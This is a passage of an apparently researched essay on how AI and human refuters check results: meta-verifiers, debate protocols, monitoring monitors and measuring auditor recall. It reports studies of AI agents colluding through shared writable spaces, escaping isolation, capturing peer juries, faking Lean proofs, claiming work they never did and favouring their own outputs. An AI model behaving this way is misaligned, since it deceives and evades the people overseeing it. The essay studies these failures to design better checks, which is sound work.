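R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 if it does not. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score no longer compensates for an invented problem. The verifier that blamed the fourth step would now earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

With the extra reward, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to get high grades from this same meta-verifier, some of the gain may come from learning what earns a high grade rather than from giving better reasons. Mathematicians would have to grade reports from before and after the change to settle this.

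The approach relies on the observation that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, which probably holds well beyond mathematics. Shao and colleagues later relied on this to replace human graders. They ran the verifier several times on each new proof and had the model vote on whether each reported problem was real. A proof received a low score only if the vote confirmed enough of the reports that gave it that score. If the vote confirmed no problems in any report, the proof counted as correct. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But the vote only removes false refutations, so a proof passes if every run of the verifier misses its error.

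### A critic for the reviewer

Qiu and Gill used a simpler version of the same check, adding a critic with no special training to a code reviewer. They prompted the critic to check whether each problem the reviewer flagged was real and whether the reviewer had missed any. At first the critic could only agree or disagree, and the discussion continued until the two reached a consistent review, so the easiest way to finish was to give in. In one case the critic dropped a real bug after a confident reply that cited no code. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus". A panel whose reviewers worked separately found the bug in that case.

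The revised prompts require cited evidence and specify how the reviewer handles a disputed finding. If the critic cites code against the finding, the reviewer has to revise it. If the critic raises a concern without citing code, the reviewer keeps or drops the finding according to what the code shows, so confidence alone no longer settles the dispute.

The new prompts raised the system's score from 0.457 to 0.533, but that is only 0.03 higher than the 0.503 scored by a simpler arrangement of two reviewers who did not communicate. The score is an imperfect measure of false refutations because a real bug that the human reviewers overlooked counts as a false alarm.

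Evidence also has to be relevant. In another test, a coding agent had to add one option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The agent made extra changes in response, and its code failed the tests. An agent with no reviewer wrote a shorter solution that passed. The review system still solved more of the 500 tasks overall, 75.2% compared with 71.6% without it. But a critic should probably also ask whether each objection matters to the claim under review.

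### The producer's right of reply

The producer usually knows the work best, so it can often spot a false refutation fastest. Bryan and colleagues mention a study of fundraising letters in which 11.8% of recipients gave money. A replication sent a mass email instead and found that the wording made no difference, but fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated. With so few donations, an effect of wording could not have been visible. Anyone could have noticed this problem, but the original researchers had the strongest reason to look for it.

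A reply is most useful when it leads to a better test. Gerber's first experiment on voting took place just before primary elections, nearly half of which were uncontested. Bryan and his colleagues objected that being "a voter" means little in an election that nobody notices. Gerber's team rejected the objection at the time but used prominent elections in its second experiment. Without the objection, there might have been no second dataset to reanalyse.

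A producer can also talk its way out of a valid refutation, as the code reviewer did. Qiu and Gill's rule for their reviewer can apply to producers too: a reply counts only if it cites a line of code, a data file or a test result that the adjudicator can check.

The curl maintainers wrote the code and also decide whether a report about it is right. A maintainer with too many reports has an obvious reason to call a vulnerability just a bug. Since late October 2026 they have handled the less serious reports in public, mainly to cope with the volume. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that these made up over 90% of submissions in recent years. The change also lets outsiders check the verdicts. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg invites anyone to help the project "stay honest" and promises to reconsider a rejected report if someone makes a convincing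 case, so the refuter can also contest a verdict.

### Paying only for confirmed findings

Paying refuters only for confirmed findings is not enough to prevent false refutations. Curl's bug bounty rewarded flaws rather than reports, but it still attracted false reports because sending one takes almost no effort.

Suppose a report takes $1 of effort and has a 2% chance of winning a $500 prize. The expected prize is $10, so the report is worthwhile for the sender even though 49 out of 50 such reports are false. If each report takes $50 of a maintainer's time to check, the project spends $2,500 per real flaw found, five times the prize.

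One remedy is a deposit that the refuter loses if the adjudicator rejects the report. With a $20 deposit, the same report has an expected loss of about $11, and a report is worth sending only if its chance of success is above about 4%. A larger deposit would raise that threshold but also discourage honest refuters who have a real but uncertain finding, or who distrust the adjudicator. An easier option with AI agents is for whoever runs the refuter to subtract the cost of checking each objection from its reward.

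If the prize grows with severity, reporters have a reason to exaggerate. A reporter who calls a $500 flaw critical might win 20 times as much and loses nothing if the adjudicator disagrees. The adjudicator could discourage this by reducing the payment when the claimed severity is far too high.

Paying only for confirmed findings also doesn't prevent duplicates, which may all be correct. Most of the error reports that overwhelmed Donald Knuth were repeats. He explains in *Moratorium* (2026) that he insists on verifying everything himself, so even a correct report takes up his time. A public list of known errors should help. Stenberg wants curl's incorrect reports published too, which would let refuters check whether the maintainers have already rejected an objection.

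### A checker with few false alarms

Checking papers with AI doesn't always produce false refutations. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) describes how the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and was right about all five. Some of the mistakes were published theorems that have counterexamples.

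In one of the five papers, which Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem that his co-author had already noticed. It wrote that the theorem still seemed to hold after a correction, which is how a refuter should report a flaw that doesn't overturn the result. If it had claimed that the theorem was false, that would have been a false refutation, even though the mistake in the proof was real.

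All five flags were correct, but that result is compatible with a long-run accuracy as low as about 48%, so it doesn't show that such checks are nearly always right. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

Still, several things may explain the difference from the curl bounty. Nobody was paying for flags, and the AI could report that it had found nothing. Exaggerating a flaw is also harder in mathematics, because a single counterexample, however obscure, makes a theorem false, whereas a bug is a vulnerability only if it could do enough harm. Castillo-Ramirez could also check a specific objection within minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper might take weeks.

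### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier can be wrong too, so another model could check its verdicts. Suppose a refuter raises 200 objections, half of them valid, and a meta-verifier accepts 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones. It accepts 95 valid objections and 20 invalid ones, so 83% of what it accepts is valid. A second meta-verifier that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes would keep about 90 of the valid objections and four of the invalid ones, raising the valid share to 96%. But if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts all 115 and the share stays at 83%. Models share many of their mistakes, so adding more of them may improve accuracy very little while making the result look better tested.

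A program can end the regress because its output doesn't depend on persuasion. If a refuter claims that a certain input crashes the software, the adjudicator runs the software on that input. But a program tests only what someone wrote it to test. OSS-Scanner supplied reproducers with its reports, which could show that a bug occurs but not that it deserves to be called a vulnerability, because that depends on how much harm the maintainers are willing to tolerate. People still had to make that judgment, and others can dispute it.

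In mathematics, a counterexample or a computer-checked proof leaves less to argue about, once someone confirms that it addresses the theorem as the paper states it. Refuters have an advantage here because one counterexample is enough, whereas a producer who wants certainty may need to formalise the whole proof.

Claims about the world need new evidence. Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis of the same data mostly adds plausible stories, and that only an experiment can rule them out. For vitamin D, researchers could randomly assign people to take supplements or a placebo and compare their symptoms. The dispute about voters shows that even an experiment may not be enough. Gerber's second test was a randomised experiment that corrected the main fault in the first, but the two sides still drew opposite conclusions because they had not agreed on which days to count or which covariates to include.

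## How refuters are gamed, captured or left idle

Producers usually object when a refuter wrongly rejects a sound result, but nobody may notice when a flawed one gets past. Even without intending to, producers who keep whatever passes, or train on it, will also keep the flawed results that the refuter misses.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a refuter has a 70% chance of catching a flaw, and a producer submits five variants of a flawed result. If the five checks are independent, the refuter catches all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so at least one variant passes 83% of the time. Even with a 95% chance of catching each flaw, at least one variant would pass 23% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the refuter would need about a 99% chance of catching each flaw.

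In practice, a producer's repeated attempts to get a flawed result past a refuter are rarely independent. If the refuter always misses the same 30% of flaws, rewording a flaw doesn't help, and its chance of passing stays at 30% however many times the producer tries. But a producer that reads the reasons for each rejection can move towards the flaws the refuter misses, so five such attempts may succeed more often than five independent ones.

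Single attempts at many problems also let errors through. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a partly automated screening of 700 problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. It flagged 212 candidate solutions, but graders examined 200 of them and found only 63 correct.

One remedy is to limit the number of attempts. The limit has to apply to the claim and to the producer's operator, because an operator allowed one attempt per agent can start five agents to get five attempts. A strict limit also hurts honest producers, who ought to fix a flaw and submit again.

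The adjudicator can instead count every attempt and add a refuter each time. Suppose the first variant faces one refuter, the second faces two, and so on up to five, and a variant fails if any refuter catches the flaw. If each refuter independently misses the flaw 30% of the time, the first variant has a 30% chance of passing, the second 9% and the third 2.7%. The chance that at least one of the five passes is 39%, mostly from the first attempt, compared with 83% if each variant faces only one refuter. Each extra refuter may also raise a false alarm about a sound result, so the adjudicator should check objections before rejecting anything.

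This requires a record of all attempts, including those the producer withdrew. The producer should also state what it changed, so that a refuter with the earlier objections can check that the old flaw is gone. Another refuter should examine the new version without seeing those objections, so that they don't influence its search.

The final check should come from a refuter the producer has not faced before, much as machine-learning researchers keep test questions out of the training data. Some refuters can explain their objections during the work, and a different one can give the final verdict. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, a fresh agent reviewed every result. But a fresh agent that runs on a model the producer has already learned to satisfy will have the same weaknesses. The producer also learns something from each rejection, so the adjudicator should periodically replace even a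 refuter reserved for the final check.

### Arguments too large to check

A producer may need only one attempt if the argument is so large that nobody can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that when people debated in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

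Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Suppose a producer claims that the number is prime and offers two statements in support:

- It has no factor between 2 and some number X.
- It has no factor between X and its square root.

RSA-2048 is not prime, so it must have a factor no larger than its square root, and the refuter knows that one of the statements is false. If the refuter could always tell which one, it could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. But nobody is known to be able to factor RSA-2048, so the refuter can say only that there is an error somewhere.

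An honest refuter may know that an obfuscated argument contains an error without being able to locate it, but a dishonest refuter can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the adjudicator sees a long argument in which almost every step they check is correct, and a refuter who insists that some other step is wrong. If the adjudicator accepts vague objections, sound results will fail whenever their arguments are long, but if they require a specific error, obfuscated results will pass.

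Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, because an adjudicator can run the quick test, which refutes the conclusion without locating the error. Obfuscation does more harm when no such test exists. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track. The debater supports a wrong answer with a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being false, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument rests on several false claims, and even the debater doesn't know which ones.

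If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is false, an adjudicator who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. This is a problem for AI research because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI can reach an answer by a short computation but be unable to write out a version humans can check, because that version is too long.

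Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a form of debate in which the refuter doesn't have to locate the flaw. They call the producer the prover and the refuter the estimator. Simplified, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely each possible answer is.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
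3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in the same way, and the debate continues until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the size of the estimator's error if it is right about the error's direction, and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The estimator's payoff is the opposite. The prover also has a chance to win a small reward at the start, and that chance is higher if the estimator considers its answer probable.

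Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One range does, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. If the prover picks a range at random and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten it is right and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. It can gain on average only by knowing more than the estimator about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep such gains close to zero on average, with not much more computing than the prover uses.

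An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim that could come up and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study becomes at most a 4% doubt about the majority. In an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, so a 0.1% doubt about each step could become a 100% doubt about the conclusion.

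The protocol therefore suits pooled evidence better than long chains of reasoning. Instability does not help a dishonest prover, because the estimator's guarantee doesn't depend on stability. But the protocol will reject a sound argument that has no stable version. This limitation matters less for mathematical proofs, since a proof assistant can check all 1,000 steps.

The amount of computation the estimator needs is also a concern. The proved limit on it grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The theorem guarantees that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find one. In an earlier version of the paper, the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed.

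### Paying refuters to keep looking

A refuter can also let flaws through by not looking for them. If 95% of results are sound, a refuter paid a flat fee can approve everything and be right 95% of the time with no effort. Hiring a second refuter to watch the first doesn't solve this, because the second has the same incentive not to look.

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposed a way to catch a monitor who never looks. The principal, who employs both a worker and the monitor, secretly arranges for the worker to commit some faults. Because the principal knows about these faults, they can tell when the monitor fails to report them.

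Suppose the principal plants faults in 5% of results, and checking a result costs the refuter $10 in effort. The refuter earns $300 for each planted fault it reports and pays a $20 fine for each objection to a sound result. For simplicity, assume that the results have no other flaws and that a refuter who checks never makes a mistake.

| Refuter's strategy | Expected reward | Expected fine | Effort | Average profit per result |
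|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything without looking | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Object to everything without looking | $15 | $19 | $0 | −$4 |
| Check each result | $15 | $0 | $10 | $5 |

Checking is the only profitable strategy. The principal can make the arranged faults rarer if it raises the reward. With one fault in 200 results, for example, the reward has to exceed $2,000.

Planting errors does less damage in research than in a factory, where a deliberate fault can spoil a product, because a principal can plant the error in a copy of a result and discard the copy afterwards. But results without planted errors may still contain unknown flaws, so an adjudicator has to examine any objection to them before imposing a fine. Planted errors can also be used to measure recall. They should resemble real errors, or the refuter will learn to find only the planted kind.

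### When the refuter is a copy of the producer

Rahman's method fails if the refuter can tell which faults the principal arranged. The worker knows which ones they are and could tell the refuter. Two people would have to agree to cheat this way, and either could betray the other, but two copies of one AI model may be able to cooperate without an agreement because they tend to make the same choices.

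Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, measured this with a four-question quiz. Each copy of a model had private notes with the answers to two of the questions. The prompt forbade sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies. All the copies could write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read what another had written there only by guessing the page's exact title.

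Across five models, pairs of copies obtained an average of 17% of their missing answers this way, and groups of 128 copies obtained 56%. The copies often chose the same title without discussion. Qwen3-8B, for example, used the question's wording as the title about half the time.

The rule against sharing did not reliably prevent collusion. Tan and colleagues tested 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule, and it reduced collusion in eight of them. The tendency to collude varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule but did so in 55% of its opportunities without it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 essentially never colluded either way. The experiment did not test whether copies would approve a faulty result, which is a bigger step than passing on a quiz answer.

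When Tan and colleagues mixed copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B in one group, the copies colluded less than the average for the two models alone, weighted by the number of copies of each. The two models favoured different titles, so copies mostly found notes by others of the same model. This is a reason to use a refuter from another developer even if the two models have similar blind spots.

If the producer and refuter have to be copies of each other, the principal can plant the errors after the producer has finished, so that the producer can't tell the refuter where they are. The principal should also remove any place where both can write, which can be difficult. In 2026, agents meant to work in isolation used an internal package registry to exchange messages, and other agents meant to have read-only internet access made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki.

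A human producer and refuter with different employers have different wages and careers to protect, but two copies of a model have only the tendencies they acquired in training, so separate pay doesn't give them separate interests. If that training rewarded the model for getting results approved, the refuting copy may also have learned to prefer approval. Gusev and Bernal Neira's survey mentions a milder bias that requires no collusion, in which models acting as reviewers favoured their own outputs.

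### Adjudicators who never rule or take a side

A refuter can find a real flaw and still achieve nothing if nobody rules on it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes a network in which researchers publish and criticise papers without a central journal. In a simulation with the default rules, 98% of honest criticisms remained unresolved. Settling a criticism required evidence from other participants who had independently looked at the paper, and poor papers attracted few of them, so the criticisms that mattered most were especially likely to stall. An organiser could avoid this by assigning an adjudicator to each refutation and withholding approval of the result until the adjudicator rules.

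Adjudicators may also have reasons to be lenient. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 repeated games in which five AI players could contribute to a common fund and a leader could fine those who didn't. Players could also offer the leader bribes. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders less if those players had offered a bribe, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first. Publishing the contributions, bribes and fines had mixed effects on how much players contributed, so openness alone is not a reliable remedy.

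In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5, players rarely offered bribes, but the leaders set fines so badly that they eroded the gains from cooperation, so an honest adjudicator can still do the job poorly. According to research that Gusev and Bernal Neira survey, misleading text in a submission can also manipulate adjudicators that are language models.

### Captured juries

A jury is harder to bribe or mislead than one adjudicator, but a large enough group can take it over. The Google DeepMind paper *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (2026) tested this with 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures written in the proof-checking language Lean. Most of the agents used Gemini 4 models, and the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) summarises the results.

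The jury is necessary because Lean can accept an agent's work that doesn't prove the intended statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a group of research agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. In another study they cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The fraud in DeepMind's simulations was presumably similar.

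Without governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent, and the fraudulent proofs accumulated in the agents' shared library. When agents could judge and punish each other, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. But a dishonest bloc of about half the agents could capture the juries and use them to remove honest agents.

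A simple calculation suggests that a bloc with half the agents is so dangerous because each expulsion makes the next one easier. Suppose a jury has 15 seats, each filled by an independent random draw, and decides by majority. A bloc with 30% of the agents controls about 5% of juries. A bloc with 50% controls half of them, and a larger jury would not change that. If a bloc of 50 then expels ten of the 50 honest agents, its share rises to 56% and it controls about 67% of juries.

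Shared errors can weaken a jury even without a dishonest bloc. In one experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

In DeepMind's simulations, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than ordinary juries of peers. This makes sense if a bloc attempting a takeover can't increase its share of the jury by adding producers or expelling honest ones. But a small, permanent body becomes a target itself. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* lists capture of the committee among the risks of its design.

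The same danger arises when one party owns the whole system. In an experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), ten agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. The host ran the guard that blocked forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged every report of a violation. The researchers made it dishonest, so it let its own agents break the rules and deleted the evidence. In another version, the host was still prepared to lie, but nobody had to rely on its word because it never ruled on its own agents' entries, and an honest organisation supplied the proof when someone reported another organisation's agent.

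Whoever operates the agent that produced a result should not keep the only copy of the data or choose the adjudicator. An adjudicator that is a program also needs protection from the agents it judges. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests whether language models can prove conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. It gives agents control of their working environment but checks their proofs in a separate one that they can't reach, and only the text of the proof passes between the two.

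The researchers then rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions on 492 conjectures with a second program. It confirmed every accepted solution except those for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also verified two proofs that the first program had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

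## What it is worth when a result survives

When a refuter looks for flaws in a result and finds none, the result becomes more believable. How much more depends on how often the refuter catches flaws, how often it objects to sound results, and how likely the result was to be sound before anyone checked it.

### From survival to a probability

Suppose 80% of a producer's results are sound, and the refuter has 30% recall and a 16% false-positive rate, as did an AI auditor in one of the studies below. This is what would happen to 1,000 results.

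| | Sound | Flawed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 128 | 60 | 188 |
| Survived | 672 | 140 | 812 |

Of the 812 surviving results, 672 (83%) are sound, only three percentage points above the 80% before the check. The flags are not very informative either, since only 60 of the 188 flagged results (32%) are flawed.

For a starting probability p, recall r and false-positive rate f, the probability that a surviving result is sound is:

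p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

The numerator is the share of all results that are sound and survive. The denominator adds the share that are flawed but survive. With 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the formula gives a 97% probability that a surviving result is sound.

Survival multiplies the odds that a result is sound by (1 − f) / (1 − r). A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The weak refuter's multiplier is 0.84 / 0.70, or 1.2, which raises the odds to 4.8 to 1. The strong refuter's is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which raises them to 36 to 1.

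The multiplier depends mainly on recall. If the weak refuter stopped raising false alarms, 85% of its survivors would be sound instead of 83%. If its recall rose to 90% and its false alarms stayed the same, 97% would be sound. A low false-positive rate matters more to whoever has to deal with the objections. If a refuter flags sound and flawed results equally often, the multiplier is 1, and surviving it is no evidence that a result is sound, however harsh its reviews are.

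The formula assumes that the producer submits each result once. Repeated submissions let more flawed results through.

### The starting probability

Even a multiplier of 9 leaves many flawed survivors if most submitted results are flawed. *Into the Unknown* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough starting probability for papers written entirely by AI agents. Ten scientists suggested 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then wrote the 135 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues later studied. None met every condition, and only 21 passed the integrity check. The agents most often failed it by claiming work they hadn't done, describing methods that didn't match their code, or reporting numbers that contradicted their own records.

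The table uses the pass rate on the integrity check as the starting probability. The last two columns are for the weak and strong refuters from the example above.

| Producer | Papers that passed | Sound after surviving the weak refuter | Sound after surviving the strong refuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 (73%) | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 (40%) | 44% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 30% | 77% |
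| All nine agents | 21 of 135 (16%) | 18% | 62% |

The other six agents had no passes. So a clean report from the same refuter can mean very different things for two producers. An adjudicator should therefore keep a record of how often each producer's earlier results held up.

These starting probabilities are uncertain. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, may have been lenient towards papers by another copy of itself, although it graded each paper four times and Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the benchmark combined the verdicts. A paper also failed if it broke a single integrity condition. Some of those faults, such as a miscounted training run, would not overturn the main result, so the share of papers with a sound main result is probably higher than 16%.

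### Three very different measurements

Researchers usually measure recall with planted errors, as in the *BMJ* trial, and false positives on clean copies. Three studies from September to November 2026, one of which used the producer's own errors, reached very different figures.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) needed to check 1,000 economics papers that their AI system had written about the effects of public policies. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they drew up a list of error types, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), and built a benchmark to measure how many of these errors a model detects. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

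Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy contained about four errors. Twelve reviewing systems read the papers, including the team's own, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves the cited papers.

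*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used errors that a model made itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions and could see some of the tests for each. Dong kept 110 functions that passed those tests but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, came from another developer and never saw the hidden tests.

| | CRED | Skepthical benchmark | Dong's code study |
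|---|---|---|---|
| Work checked | Economics papers | Preprints in two fields | Short programs |
| Flaws | One error per paper, of a listed type | About four planted errors per copy | Natural errors that had passed the visible tests |
| Recall | 99% for the best model | 2% to 81%, depending on the system and field | 11% for one reading, 30% for eight |
| False positives | Precision measured for another model | Below 10% for most systems | 16% after eight readings |

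One reason for the gap is that an earlier check had already caught the easy errors in Dong's case, while nobody had tried to catch the planted errors before the reviewers did. In practice, a refuter usually gets work that the producer has already tested, so its situation is closer to that of Dong's auditor.

Some of Dong's errors may also have been impossible to find. Auditors from three model families all missed 57 of the 110 errors. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters judged that the written instructions didn't make clear which answer would pass the hidden tests. One of the raters had also run the studies, and no human checked the ratings. But if the ratings are right, the 30% partly reflects how vague the benchmark's instructions are.

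The share of errors found depends heavily on the model. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and GPT-5.5 found about 60%. A 978-line prompt raised Gemini's figure to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

Access to more material also helps an auditor find errors. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), an auditor that could read the complete record of an AI research project scored 96.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines recall with the accuracy of the objections. That project kept unusually thorough records, so an auditor with only the paper would probably do worse.

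The studies also count different things. The subtle errors in the Skepthical benchmark include typing mistakes, which matter little when trying to refute a result. The false-positive rates may not be comparable either, because Zubeldia and colleagues judged objections one at a time, while the survival formula uses the share of sound results that receive any objection. If a reviewer raises ten objections per paper and each has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of sound papers will receive at least one false objection.

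At face value, CRED's 99% recall would make survival almost conclusive. Even if the verifier also flagged half of all sound papers, a paper with an 80% chance of being sound beforehand would have a 99.5% chance after surviving. However, the 99% applies to papers with one error of a listed type, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors. That drop may matter less for refutation, since one fatal error is enough. If a verifier has an independent 50% chance of finding each of three fatal errors, it finds at least one 88% of the time.

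They also found that the verifiers' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match how often the verifiers were right. A project therefore can't use it to decide which papers no longer need a human reader.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their planted errors may not match the natural mix of errors. Planted errors are probably also easier to catch, because someone who edits one sentence of a finished paper usually leaves the rest unchanged, so a false number in the abstract contradicts the true one in a table. A producer who makes a real mistake usually believes the wrong result and repeats it throughout the paper, as with the 78% in the leaked-test example.

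Dong tested both kinds of error in a second study, using small research reports that each came with a program, a run log and a results file. In 49 reports, Dong planted an inconsistency between these files. In another 25, Dong put the same wrong value, such as one 1,000 times too large, in the log, the results file and the report. An automated checker that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the other 25.

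An AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out from the code what the answer should have been. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the flags rested on wrong calculations, so 21 were sound. The auditor could check answers from the code alone because the programs were small enough to work through by hand. A refuter facing a month-long experiment would have to run the code.

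If someone had tested the tracing program only on inconsistent reports, its recall would have been 100%, and passing it would have seemed like proof that a report was correct. But passing was no evidence that a report was free of errors carried consistently throughout. A more realistic way to plant an error is to alter the data or code at the start of the work, then rerun everything and write up the outcome. For the leaked test, this would mean adding test questions to the training data and retraining the model. This takes more work than editing a sentence, but the resulting paper would be consistent, as it would be if the producer had made the mistake.

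Researchers can also test models on errors that people have already found in published work. Dong cites a 2025 benchmark, SPOT, on which no model found more than 21.1% of errors serious enough to need a published correction, and at most 6.1% of any model's objections were correct. The best models of early 2025 found around 30% of CRED's errors, so recall on natural errors was not dramatically worse at that time, although the two tests cover different kinds of work. Testing current models on SPOT would show whether recall on natural errors has risen as fast as recall on CRED. Corrected papers still provide only errors that somebody noticed.

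The clean copies can be misleading too. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean reports, an apparent false-positive rate of 16%. Dong read every flag and found that eight identified real mistakes, which Dong had introduced by accident. The true false-positive rate was closer to 5%.

### Reading the same work again

In Dong's study of short programs, the auditor caught 10.7% of the flawed programs in one reading. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). The eight actual readings caught 30.0%, because the auditor kept finding the same flaws and missing the same others.

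The table applies the survival formula to several of Dong's arrangements, again starting from 80%. In all but the last row, a program counts as flagged if any reading produced an objection serious enough to block it.

| Auditor | Flawed programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Odds multiplier | Sound after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.20 | 83% |
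| Three model families, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.24 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 1.33 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.00 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings, counting any objection | 59.1% | 34.0% | 1.61 | 87% |

Twenty readings by three model families caught many more flaws than eight readings by one. But a program that survived the twenty readings was hardly more likely to be correct than one that survived the eight, because the pooled auditors also rejected over a third of the correct programs.

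The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are based on the same readings. The model raised objections to most of the flawed programs but rarely rated them as serious, so someone who looked only at its blocking verdicts would have thought it useless. Its developer also made the model that wrote the programs, but the two rows differ only because they count different objections.

Dong also added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, asking it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Recall rose by 30.9 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 20.7. Adding these increases to the figures for eight readings would give roughly 61% recall and a 37% false-positive rate. The share of survivors that are sound would rise from 83% to 87%. But d′, which measures how well the auditor tells faulty programs from correct ones, would rise only from about 0.5 to 0.6, so the extra sentence mainly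 made the auditor object more often. A smaller test, in which the producer revised its programs after reading the objections, left it unclear whether the extra sentence led to more correct code.

Checking a result with a second method can add more than reading it a second time. In Dong's study of scientific data, a program that checked tables against their documentation caught 92 of 140 planted faults, and an AI auditor caught 65. Together they caught 112, or 80%, close to the 82% expected if their misses were unrelated. They flagged 3% of the clean tables, so if a table had an 80% chance of being clean beforehand, passing both checks would raise that chance to about 95%. The auditor caught swapped columns and mixed units that the program had no rule for, while the program caught duplicated rows, which the auditor always missed.

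### Accepting only what every check accepts

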